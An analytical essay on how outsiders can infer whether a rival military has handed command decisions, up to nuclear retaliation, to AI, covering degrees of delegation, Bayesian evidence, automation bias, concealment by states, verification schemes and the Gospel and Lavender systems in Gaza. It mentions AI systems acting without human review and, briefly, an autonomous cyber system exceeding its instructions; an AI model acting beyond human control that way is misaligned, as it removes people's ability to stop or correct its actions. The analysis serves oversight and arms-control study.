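# Inferring how far a rival military has delegated command to AI

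## What it means to delegate command to AI

Delegating command to artificial intelligence means letting an AI system make a military decision that a human commander would otherwise make. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, pick out targets and draft plans. American and Chinese leaders have both endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it is hard to check from abroad whether practice matches such statements. A rival can't watch decisions being made inside another country's headquarters, so it has to judge from how fast the military acts, how it behaves in a crisis, which weapons it fields, what it buys, and how it writes its doctrine and runs its exercises. That judgement requires a definition first, because "AI in command" can refer to very different arrangements.

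### Command decisions

Military doctrine gives "command" a fairly exact meaning. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the Australian Defence Force's definition, which has five elements. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and means carrying out orders. Of the five elements, decision-making is the one an AI system can most plausibly take over. Nobody can court-martial a machine, so an officer will remain accountable and be named on the order even where the machine makes every decision.

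Military decisions fall into three levels. A tactical decision concerns a single engagement, such as whether a battery fires at a particular truck. An operational decision arranges many engagements into a campaign by setting, for example, which air bases to hit in the first week and where to commit the reserve. At the strategic level, a government decides whether to fight, for what ends, and with which weapons, including nuclear weapons.

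How far a military delegates command to AI depends partly on whether the decisions are tactical or strategic. Tactical decisions are frequent and their results are soon visible, so a military can test a machine on them. Strategic decisions are rare, and nobody has a record of past nuclear exchanges on which to train or test a machine. A military may therefore delegate a great deal at one level and nothing at the other, so an estimate of how far it has delegated needs to specify which decisions it covers.

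### Four degrees of delegation

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of public opinion in nine countries, sorts military AI by how much authority passes from people to machines: decision support, a human in the loop, and autonomous use. For judging a rival, it helps to distinguish four degrees by splitting autonomous use according to whether a person can still stop the machine, since that may be decisive.

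1. Decision support: the AI system sorts information or drafts options, and a human decides.
2. Human approval: the system proposes a specific action, and nothing happens until a person says yes (often called "in the loop").
3. Human veto: the system acts unless a person stops it (often called "on the loop").
4. Action without review: the system acts, and no person has the chance to stop it in time.

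With decision support, an AI system advises staff, who can still put together a plan it never listed. With human approval, the system proposes an action and a person can only accept or reject it. With a human veto, the system acts unless a person stops it. If the responsible person is asleep, dead or out of contact, the action therefore goes ahead under a veto, whereas nothing happens if approval is required.

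Governments do not share a vocabulary for human control over AI. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) describes limited clarity about national positions and what "in the loop", "on the loop" and "meaningful human control" mean. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He worries that without one, the two could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

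Public sources only partly show how far militaries had delegated command to AI by 2026. The Pentagon has concentrated its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and used it to support analysis and planning in Iran, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection was behind the American air strikes there. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, saw a larger role for AI in the same war. He cited its AI-directed strikes as a sign that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, The Straits Times reported. None of these accounts describes an AI system running a campaign without review.

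### Formal and effective delegation

Any of the four degrees can describe formal delegation, meaning who decides under the rules, or effective delegation, meaning who determines the outcome in practice, and the two may differ.

In a hypothetical case, regulations require a major to approve every strike that a targeting system proposes, and the system proposes sixty in an hour. To check a strike properly, the major has to pull up fresh imagery, look for civilians and find out whether the target has moved. This takes ten minutes, so he can check only six strikes in that hour. For the other fifty-four he can refuse, guess or click yes. If he clicks yes, his headquarters has a record of human approval for strikes that got almost no review.

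Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, can set in even when there is time to check. People who use a system that is usually right learn that checking seldom finds an error. They may also have to explain why they rejected its advice, which they rarely have to do when they accept it. Jungherr and colleagues, drawing on research into human-machine interaction from the 1990s, note that people who monitor automated systems can lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in. They add that the pressure and complexity of military operations may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". It is an open question how strongly findings about people who monitor automated systems apply to a general and his staff in wartime. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control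 of military SI* that without defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

However, a high rate of agreement with the machine does not prove effective delegation. Suppose a commander accepts 98 out of 100 proposals. If those 98 were sound and he rejected two bad ones, he has delegated very little. If he would have accepted any hundred proposals, he has delegated everything. The records could be identical in both cases, because the difference lies in what he would have done had the machine been wrong. He may not know that himself, so a government can sincerely but mistakenly say that humans make its military decisions.

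An AI system can also have less authority in practice than the rules give it, because officers who distrust it may override it or switch it off. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* treats the capacity to decide as distributed between people and AI. In this view, the capacity arises from their interaction and can't be understood by studying either alone. If that's right, a rival who obtained the full regulations and a complete inventory of the software would still not know how much command had been delegated in practice.

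### Predelegation, fixed rules and autonomous weapons

Senior commanders give up decisions in other ways as well, and from a distance these are easy to confuse with delegation to AI.

Predelegation means giving lower-ranking humans authority in advance to act without a further order. A submarine captain might hold standing permission to fire if an enemy destroys fleet headquarters. A human still makes the judgement, but at a lower rank. Mission command is a milder, related practice used in everyday operations. A superior sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates work out the rest. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, as Hepworth and colleagues note, though Western militaries vary a good deal in how they apply it. Units used to working this way can act quickly without consulting anyone, even if they use no AI.

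Under a fixed automatic rule, a set condition triggers a set action. For example, a system might send the launch order if sensors register nuclear explosions and the line to the capital is dead. The Soviet Perimeter system, meant to secure retaliation after the loss of the leadership, is roughly of this kind. Whoever wrote the rule made the decision in advance and could state exactly what would trigger it. Nobody can do that for a trained model, which weighs cases that its makers never listed. The distinction is less clear when a model judges whether the condition of a fixed rule holds. "If we are under attack, fire" has the form of a fixed rule, but if a model determines whether the country is under attack, the model is making the decision that matters.

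Autonomy in a single weapon is different from command. The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which Hepworth and colleagues call the most commonly cited definition. A drone that picks one tank out of several inside a patrol area meets that definition, but the officer who sent it still chose the area, the hour and the purpose. An AI system would be exercising command if it had decided to send the drones. American policy has begun to link weapon autonomy with command. Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive so that AI respects the chain of command.

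### A retaliatory strike order

Historically, the human in the loop in nuclear command verified and analysed information from the command system, dealt with technical faults, and made the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*. A military can hand these jobs to AI separately, so a single order can be delegated to any of the four degrees.

If sensors indicate that missiles are heading for a country's air bases and silos, a person or a machine has to decide whether to fire back, at what, and when.

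With decision support, a model combines the radar and satellite data and estimates a 90 percent chance that an attack is real. Generals argue about the figure. The head of state hears three options, including one the model didn't suggest, and chooses. An outsider with good intelligence would see the same things as if the country had no AI: leaders moving to shelters, heavy traffic between command posts, and then either a launch or no launch, after a delay that is hard to predict.

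Under human approval, the AI system prepares a complete order with targets, weapons and timing, and the head of state approves or rejects it. Outside observers see a shorter delay before launch because the system has replaced much of the staff work. The launch still requires one person's approval, so it can't happen if an enemy has cut communications with that person. If the leader takes four minutes to approve an order, observers abroad can't tell whether that time went to considering the decision or to working out how to enter it.

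Under a human veto, for example, the system might start a five-minute countdown to launch that only an order from the leadership can cancel. If the order comes, an outsider might see preparations begin and then stop. If nobody can reach the leadership, the missiles launch. Over many such incidents, which could occur in a conventional missile war, the delays before launch would tend to cluster around five minutes.

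Action without review removes the countdown. Once the system judges a sensor report genuine, it launches as fast as the equipment allows. An outsider would see no sign that the leadership had met or even knew, and a false alarm that the system judged genuine would lead to the same launch as a real attack. But an outsider could see nearly the same thing if an officer at the missile base had predelegated authority, or if the launch followed a fixed rule. The four degrees differ most clearly in whether the strike goes ahead when nobody answers, which becomes visible only once a crisis has gone very badly wrong.

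### Why rivals want to know

In a crisis, a warning, a pause in the bombing or a call on the hotline is an attempt to change somebody's mind, and its chances depend on whether it reaches someone who can still stop the retaliation. Under human approval, a call that reaches the president before he approves retaliation can prevent it. Under human veto, the call has to reach him and persuade him to veto it before the countdown ends. Without human review, the call cannot prevent retaliation.

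The same holds for threats. An attacker who believes that retaliation needs one person's approval may be tempted to kill that person or cut off their communications. If the system actually fires unless someone stops it, the attack removes the only means of stopping it. The opposite error is also dangerous, because a government that wrongly believes its rival has handed retaliation to a machine may fear a false alarm so much that it considers striking first. On a smaller scale, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution has warned that an autonomous cyber system could malfunction or exceed its instructions while the country under attack struggled to tell whether the action was accidental or ordered, according to The Straits Times.

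Rivals also want to check whether promises are kept. The best-known promise dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had made this statement, as the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, noted in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Sullivan said that neither country had seemed about to give AI control of its arsenal and that the principle was simply "a good place to start", in remarks carried by Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

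The 2024 statement covers rather little. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the statement addresses, from the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which both countries have been exploring. An earlier American commitment, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, was broader. As quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, it was to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" includes the warning data and the analysis. Under the 2024 wording, an AI system could verify an attack, choose the targets, draft the order and leave the president three minutes to approve it without violating the statement. The statement rules out formally delegating a launch to AI but does not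 address automation bias.

In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) observed that China had raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but that the two had not discussed it in depth and no further talks had taken place. Trump and Xi met in Beijing later that month and in Washington in September (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the Chinese government included in its account of the Washington meeting the principle that AI must stay under human control, while the American government used its account to announce a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan sees these as confidence-building measures and notes that they include no means of enforcement or verification.

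At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi seemed to widen the promise from nuclear weapons to military action in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to VOA. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

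In late 2026, the 2024 statement is still a political declaration, accompanied by a broader, unwritten understanding. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that governments have disavowed AI that launches weapons on its own fairly easily but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Bessent's word "involved" would describe a general who reads a machine's advice, a president who approves a machine's order, and arguably an officer who only holds a veto. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that Washington and Beijing have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

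## When an observation is evidence of delegation

Washington and Beijing have no agreed way to monitor their promise of human control, so each has to judge the other by what it can observe. An observable trait is a signature of delegation if it is more common among militaries that have delegated a decision to AI than among those that haven't. A very fast response to an attack may be a signature, but it should change an observer's mind less if a military with humans in charge would often respond just as fast.

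### Bayes' rule and an invented example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest when stated in odds. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is if the rival has delegated the decision than if it hasn't. The rule is then:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

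Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has delegated the decision to return missile fire, meaning that its batteries fire without human review or fire unless a person stops them. In a border clash, the batteries fire back unusually fast. The analysts imagine 100 militaries that have delegated this decision and 100 that haven't. They guess that 80 of the first group and 40 of the second would fire back this fast, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. This doubles the odds of delegation from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the probability from 20 to 33 percent.

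The analysts then notice that batteries hundreds of kilometres apart fired within a few seconds of each other. They would expect this of 90 delegating militaries and 30 others, a ratio of 3. If the two signatures are independent, the ratios multiply to 6 and the odds of delegation become 1.5, a probability of 60 percent.

Independence means that, within each group of 100, the fast militaries are no more likely than the slow ones to fire simultaneously. That is a strong assumption, because a good communications network helps with both speed and simultaneous fire. The network is a confounder, another cause of the same observation. Suppose all 30 of the non-delegating militaries that fire simultaneously do so because of good networks, which also make them all fast. If 75 of the delegating militaries show both signatures, the joint ratio is 75 to 30, or 2.5, and the probability of delegation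 is only 38 percent.

| Observation | Of 100 militaries that delegate | Of 100 that don't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of delegation, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast response | 80 | 40 | 2 | 33% |
| Simultaneous fire | 90 | 30 | 3 | 43% |
| Both, if independent | 72 | 12 | 6 | 60% |
| Both, if good networks cause both | 75 | 30 | 2.5 | 38% |

With the confounder, seeing both signatures is weaker evidence of delegation than seeing simultaneous fire alone. Among the militaries whose batteries fire together, all 30 with humans in charge are also fast, while 15 of the 90 that delegate are slow. Once the analysts know that the batteries fired together, speed therefore points slightly towards human control.

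The absence of a signature is also evidence. If the batteries had responded slowly, the analysts would compare the 20 slow militaries that delegate with the 60 slow ones that don't. That ratio of one third would lower the probability of delegation from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

The method's weak point is that every likelihood ratio is a judgement, because nobody has a large sample of militaries whose true arrangements are known. The starting probability matters just as much. With a ratio of 6, an analyst who starts at 5 percent ends at 24 percent, while one who starts at 50 percent ends at 86 percent, even though they agree about everything they have seen. The rule does force analysts to estimate how often militaries that keep humans in charge would produce the same observation. Without it, analysts who notice that a machine would behave in a certain way can easily forget to ask whether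 a well-drilled staff would too.

Governments may not weigh evidence this way in practice. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents to examine how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how Britain judged those of Nazi Germany. The cases best fitted what she calls selective attention: leaders rely on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts, and may not change their minds even when the evidence is good. Intelligence services give priority to the weapons inventory, which they have long experience of counting. She studied political intentions and did not ask whether the judgements were correct. Still, both habits would be unhelpful for judging delegation. A president might be won over by a counterpart's personal assurance that humans decide, while the intelligence service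 counts launchers, which look the same whether a human or an AI decides to fire them.

### Fast approval and full delegation

Many observations may have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means that they leave the estimate where it was. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. An outsider can observe what a military does and when, but not how its headquarters reached the decision.
2. If a human approver accepts every proposal from an AI system, the military does exactly what the system would have done alone.
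3. If each approval takes a few seconds, the delay is lost among others, such as relaying the order or turning a launcher.
4. Fast human approval and full delegation therefore look the same from outside, and no number of such observations can tell them apart.

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data. Remote and autonomous control of a weapon can be equivalent in this way. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the same armed drone can attack under remote control or under its own computer's control, and that only the software differs. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. A headquarters is even harder to assess, because it may have no weapon of its own to photograph or recover.

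The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is somewhat too strong, since spies, defectors and intercepted messages sometimes reveal how a headquarters works. The second covers only an approver who never refuses. A careful approver might reject two proposed strikes in a hundred, and the military would then act differently from how the machine would have acted alone. But outsiders seldom know what the machine proposed, so they could not tell that two strikes had been refused. The third premise fails if the whole response is faster than a person can read a screen and press a button, or if there are more decisions than the available officers could approve.

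The equivalence also matters less when the approver accepts everything without looking, because an outsider who concludes that the machine decides is then right in substance. It matters more when the approver is quick but would refuse a bad proposal. From outside he too appears to accept everything, but he may be the only thing preventing a war over a false alarm.

### Jamming, night and an absent leader

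One reply is that the two arrangements look the same only while conditions are good. An approver has to be awake, present and in contact. An AI system that acts without approval doesn't depend on any of this, so the two should behave differently when conditions worsen. Where human approval is required, batteries should stop firing if an enemy jams their links to headquarters, approvals should be slower at four in the morning, and a strike should not happen if the only person who can approve it is on an aeroplane with a broken radio.

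The reply has merit because it compares a military with itself at different times of day, which removes much of what confounds a comparison between countries. For example, a good network speeds up the response both at noon and at four in the morning, so it can't explain a difference between the two.

But a battery may also keep firing under jamming because its captain has predelegated authority to fire when he loses contact. Suppose that half of the militaries that keep humans in charge have such an arrangement and would keep firing. The likelihood ratio for continued fire then can't exceed 2, even if every military that has delegated to AI would also keep firing. Under these assumptions, silence could be stronger evidence against delegation to AI than continued fire would be for it. If only a tenth of delegating militaries would fall silent, compared with half of the others, the likelihood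 ratio for silence is one fifth, which lowers a starting estimate of 20 percent to about 5 percent. However, an AI-controlled battery may also fall silent because jamming has cut it off from the radar data it needs.

Night is a weaker test, because headquarters work in shifts and a rested night watch may respond as quickly as the day watch. A leader's absence is also a weaker test than it looks, because presidents have deputies and a government will hide that its leader is out of contact if it can.

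None of these conditions separates an AI system from a fixed automatic rule, which also doesn't need sleep or radio contact. To tell them apart, an observer needs to see the response to an event that the rule's designers did not foresee. Kallenborn makes a similar point about massed drones. Hundreds of drones flying at once probably don't have a pilot each, but they could be following preprogrammed routes. If they change their behaviour in response to events, preprogrammed routes become a less likely explanation.

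Observing a military under changed conditions can therefore help distinguish fast human approval from delegation, at least for frequent tactical decisions. This helps much less at the strategic level, because a rival can't jam another country's nuclear command links as an experiment without risking the war it wants to avoid, and it may get to observe only one decision.

### Signals and indices

The discussion so far has assumed that the rival behaves naturally, but a government that knows it is being watched may stage what observers see. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, addressed this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, he took the sociologist Erving Goffman's ideas about how people present themselves in everyday life and applied them to bargaining between states. Jervis distinguished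 signals, which a state can easily send whether or not they are true, from indices, which observers believe because they are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the state is.

Snyder writes that scholars now commonly call signals and indices "cheap talk" and "costly signals". The match is loose, since a state sends a costly signal on purpose but may prefer to hide an index. The likelihood ratio applies to both. If a state loses nothing by saying something, states for which it is true and states for which it is false can say it equally often, and the ratio is 1.

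Some statements carry information even though making them requires no sacrifice. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager models negotiations in which a threat may cause a breach in relations that extends well beyond the issue in dispute, which gives less resolved states a reason not to bluff. His model is about threats, but something similar could apply to a private assurance that humans approve every launch, if being caught lying would wreck other agreements the government values. The assurance is then some evidence that humans do approve launches, but only to the extent that the government expects a lie to be discovered. It may reasonably expect that a lie about delegation never will be.

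Whether an observation counts as an index also depends on what the observer believes it is associated with. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of domestic unrest. An official who thinks troubled governments start wars abroad to distract their people will treat unrest as an index of aggression, while a colleague who doubts that theory will ignore it. Similarly, one analyst may read a shrinking headquarters staff as an index of delegation and another as the result of a budget cut.

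Public statements about human control are the easiest signals to fake. Published doctrine is nearly as easy, though doctrine that officers train on is harder to fake because a false version would teach them the wrong job. A rival could easily stage one exercise for foreign cameras. Years of exercises in which no officer approves a strike would be a much more damaging way to deceive observers, because the troops would learn habits they were never meant to use.

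Large purchases are hard to fake because the military has to spend the money. But they only show what a military could do, and a system bought to give orders may only ever be used to give advice. Weapons are weak evidence for the same reason when either a person or a computer can control the same hardware. The exceptions are weapons whose hardware prevents human control. Kallenborn regards it as strong evidence of autonomy if a recovered drone seems to have no means of receiving commands from a human.

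Response speed is unusual because a military can fake it in only one direction. It can always respond more slowly than it is able to, but not faster than its people and machines allow. A very fast response is therefore evidence that some of the work is automated, though this may be the staff work rather than the decision. Faking a slow response carries almost no risk in peacetime, but in a war it can lead to the loss of the batteries themselves, so crisis behaviour is generally better evidence than routine behaviour. Crises are rare, though, and they give a state its strongest reasons to deceive.

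### How a state can spoil the evidence

A state may want to appear to have delegated more or less command to AI than it has. Trager notes that states have reasons to pose as weaker than they are, to catch the other side unprepared, or as more resolved than they are, to make it back down. Hiding a capability keeps the rival from preparing countermeasures, but it also gives up any deterrence the capability would have provided.

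The simplest way to hide delegation is to add delay. An AI system that could return fire in ten seconds waits a random two to six minutes, about as long as a staff might take. The state keeps its reputation for human control, and its enemies don't learn that there is a machine to deceive with false radar returns. Designers of radars that mask how they adapt to a target have a similar aim. In the invented example, 80 of 100 delegating militaries respond fast. If half of those 80 add delay, only 40 still respond fast, the same number as among the militaries that don't delegate. Fast and slow responses then both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so response speed is no longer evidence either way, even though half of the 80 made no attempt to hide anything.

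Altmann thinks that the strongest military motive for letting machines attack on their own is probably their much shorter reaction time. A military that waits four minutes to hide its delegation gives up this advantage. It can accept the delay in exercises and minor clashes, but in a serious war it would remove it, and the rival would find out that its peacetime observations had been worthless. A sudden increase in speed at the start of a war might therefore mean that a state has just delegated a decision, or that it did so years ago and has just stopped hiding it.

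A military gives up less by keeping a nominal approver, an officer who says yes to everything. His government can truthfully say that a human approves each strike, a foreign visitor can watch him do it, and he can take the blame if a strike hits a hospital. Messages still travel to his headquarters and back, so an outsider who intercepts the traffic sees the pattern expected from human approval. The military loses a few seconds per decision and, unless the software has an exception for that case, the ability to act when the link is down. The arrangement need not be a deliberate fraud, since automation bias can turn a careful approver into a nominal one.

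A weak state that fears an attack on its leaders might falsely hint, by leaking a document or staging an exercise with no officers visible, that its missiles will launch automatically if contact with the capital is lost. If the enemy believes this, it has less reason to attack the leadership, and the state gets some of the deterrent effect of an automatic system without the risk that a faulty sensor starts a war. The enemy has to know about a system to be deterred by it, so the Soviet Union gave up most of this effect by keeping Perimeter secret.

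A state that pretends to have delegated command to AI risks a first strike from a rival that fears the AI will act on a false alarm. The bluff also contradicts any public promise of human control, so the state has to tell its enemies one thing and its diplomatic partners another. But a state might bluff despite these problems, so an analyst can't assume that every deceptive state is hiding delegation, and has to consider who gains from the impression that a piece of evidence creates.

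### Software settings and inspection

A state that keeps humans in charge might offer to let its rival inspect its systems as proof. It would first have to judge whether the inspection would do it too much harm. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) addresses this kind of problem. It examines why states have managed to limit some weapons by treaty and not others, given that nearly all military technology also has civilian uses, and attributes the difference to two properties of the technology.

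Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether the two uses need different development and production, how the owner deploys it, and how quickly one use can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, a rival needs intrusive inspection or excellent intelligence to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When integration is high, an inspector checking one item learns a great deal about others, and the host has more to lose by allowing the inspection. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", where checking requires access that no state can safely grant.

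They tested this on 24 military technologies and 29 episodes. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans could now tell them apart from a distance, so they stopped asking for inspections and signed the first agreements limiting these missiles.

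By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s satellites served conventional forces and commerce as well as nuclear strategy. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to verify a ban could disclose information that would create an unacceptable risk.

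Civilian nuclear plants are also hard to tell from military ones, yet states allow inspectors into them. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to low integration, since a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials discussing such inspections in 1967 worried about industrial espionage but mentioned no danger to the country's other forces.

A software setting that determines whether a human must approve a strike seems to belong in the dead zone. It has no size or shape, the same programmers write both versions for the same headquarters, and switching between them takes only as long as an upload. Altmann observes that even if inspectors read a weapon's control program and approved it, its owner could install a version with autonomous attack soon afterwards. Integration is probably a bigger problem for a headquarters than for a single weapon, because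 command software may connect to radars, satellites, target lists and communications. An inspector who traced how a strike order gets approved could therefore learn what the rival can see, what it would hit first and which links to cut. A general might well prefer being suspected of delegation to allowing that inspection.

This use extends the theory beyond its original scope. Vaynman and Volpe distinguish military from civilian uses, whereas a system that waits for human approval and one that acts without review are both military. They also left out technologies that only support or enhance weapons, which would probably include most command software. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, but they base this forecast on other technologies. The forecast is plausible because they judge that most of the technologies they left out would also be hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

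The dead zone doesn't rule out every agreement either. The Biological Weapons Convention exists, though Vaynman and Volpe consider it flawed because it is so hard to verify. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is similar, with no verification at all. The missile case is slightly more hopeful, because the difference that made an agreement possible came from how the two countries built and deployed their rockets. A state could likewise move human approval from software to a switch that a person has to close by hand. An inspector could examine the switch without reading the code, but would still have to trust that no other wire bypassed it.

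For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour rather than capabilities. ICRAC (2018), an international group of academics that campaigns for limits on military robots, had already taken a similar position on autonomous weapons. It considers proof that a weapon's software has no autonomous option "virtually impossible" and too intrusive, and proposes tamper-proof records of each attack instead. Altmann, who developed the idea with Mark Gubrud, explains that when a remotely operated weapon attacks, its control station would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. The weapon would separately record what it fired and when. The state that owns the weapon would keep both records. A standard algorithm would turn each record into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single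 bit and can't be turned back into the record. An international body would collect the codes at regular inspections. Months later, it could request the full record of an attack, chosen at random or because the weapons reacted suspiciously fast, and check that the codes match.

The scheme avoids the problem of disclosure fairly well, because the codes reveal nothing and the full records are released only when they no longer matter to the fighting. It could also expose a nominal approver, since the video would show an operator approving forty strikes in a minute. Extending the scheme from drones to a headquarters would be much harder, because a staff deliberates over hours and across several rooms, and the full record of how a general chose a campaign plan would stay sensitive for years. The scheme also needs the rival's consent, and Altmann himself says it is unknown whether states will release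 their records.

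## Speed and volume of decisions

If a rival won't share records of its attacks, outsiders can only count its strikes from a distance and sometimes time the gap between an event, such as a missile launcher leaving its shelter, and the attack on it. Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that AI moves the source of military advantage from explosive power to "decision tempo", which would make tempo an obvious place to look for delegation, though a headquarters that speeds up may have automated only its staff work.

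### Three measures

Response time is the time between an event and the military's reaction. Delegation shortens it by removing the minutes or hours people spend reading, arguing and approving. It does not shorten the time a radar needs to find a launcher or a missile needs to reach it.

Response time also differs between easy and hard decisions, and delegation should reduce that difference. An officer may need two minutes to approve striking a radar on an empty hilltop and forty minutes for a launcher parked beside a hospital. An AI system might decide both within seconds. In the invented figures below, data and orders take 30 minutes to travel over old communications links and one minute over new ones.

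| Who decides | Links | Radar on a hilltop | Launcher beside a hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer | Old | 32 min | 70 min | 38 min |
| Careful officer | New | 3 min | 41 min | 38 min |
| AI system | Old | 30 min | 30 min | None |
| Officer who approves everything in 20 seconds | New | 1 min | 1 min | None |

The careful officer with new links hits the radar ten times faster than the AI system with old ones, so an analyst who looked only at response time would suspect the wrong military. The difference in response time between the two targets is a better guide. It stays at 38 minutes with new links and disappears only when nobody weighs the hard case. That includes the officer who approves everything, since he has effectively delegated the decision.

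This measure is hard to use. A careful officer may refuse to strike the launcher at all, and outsiders would see only his quick decisions about easy targets. Outsiders also have to know which decisions the other side found hard, whereas analysts who study move times in chess can look at the board. And a military may delegate only the easy cases. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, suggests that a system's high-confidence identifications could authorise immediate action, while officers review its medium-confidence ones. This would produce a cluster of fast responses and a cluster of slow ones. The slow cluster would look like human control, even though the force had delegated everything in the fast one.

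The last indicator is the number of decisions a military makes per day. As long as people decide, it can make more only by adding officers or by giving each decision less time. Delegation removes that limit, so the useful figure is decisions per officer, though outsiders rarely know how many officers there are.

### A hundred targets a day

Suppose a military strikes 100 targets in a day. One officer who spends 20 seconds on each can approve them all in 33 minutes. If each review takes 30 minutes, the same targets require 50 officer-hours, which seven officers can cover in eight-hour shifts. An outsider who knows only the number of strikes can't tell whether officers reviewed the targets carefully or barely looked at them.

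Even a tenfold increase in the number of targets is weak evidence of delegation to AI. Reviewing a thousand targets at half an hour each takes 500 officer-hours, or 63 officers working eight hours each, and a large military can find that many. Volume alone therefore has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. To infer more, an analyst needs to know the size of the staff and how long they spend on each review, which a military can conceal by not publishing the figures. Counting strikes also undercounts decisions, because it leaves out the targets that officers reject.

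### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza produced the best-known dispute over review times. The Israeli army used a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose buildings and facilities to bomb. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported in 2023 that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation, which put its output at up to 100 bombing targets a day. Even at that pace, seven officers working eight-hour shifts could have spent half an hour reviewing each target. The pace suggested that software was finding the targets, but it didn't show how carefully anyone checked them. In November 2023, the army acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", as quoted in the AI Incident Database.

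That information came from six Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. They said the army treated the output of a second system, Lavender, almost as if it were a human decision, according to the text republished by Progressive Hub. Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled a militant, and at one point its list of suspects reportedly held as many as 37,000 people, according to Fortune (2024). One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was a man, in the passage excerpted by Longreads (2024). Another, identified as B., recalled that officers had made more checks at first, Common Dreams reported.

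One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Twenty officers spending half an hour on each name would need eleven weeks, working 12-hour days without a day off. The army could have done either, so even the leaked length of the list would not have shown how much review the names received.

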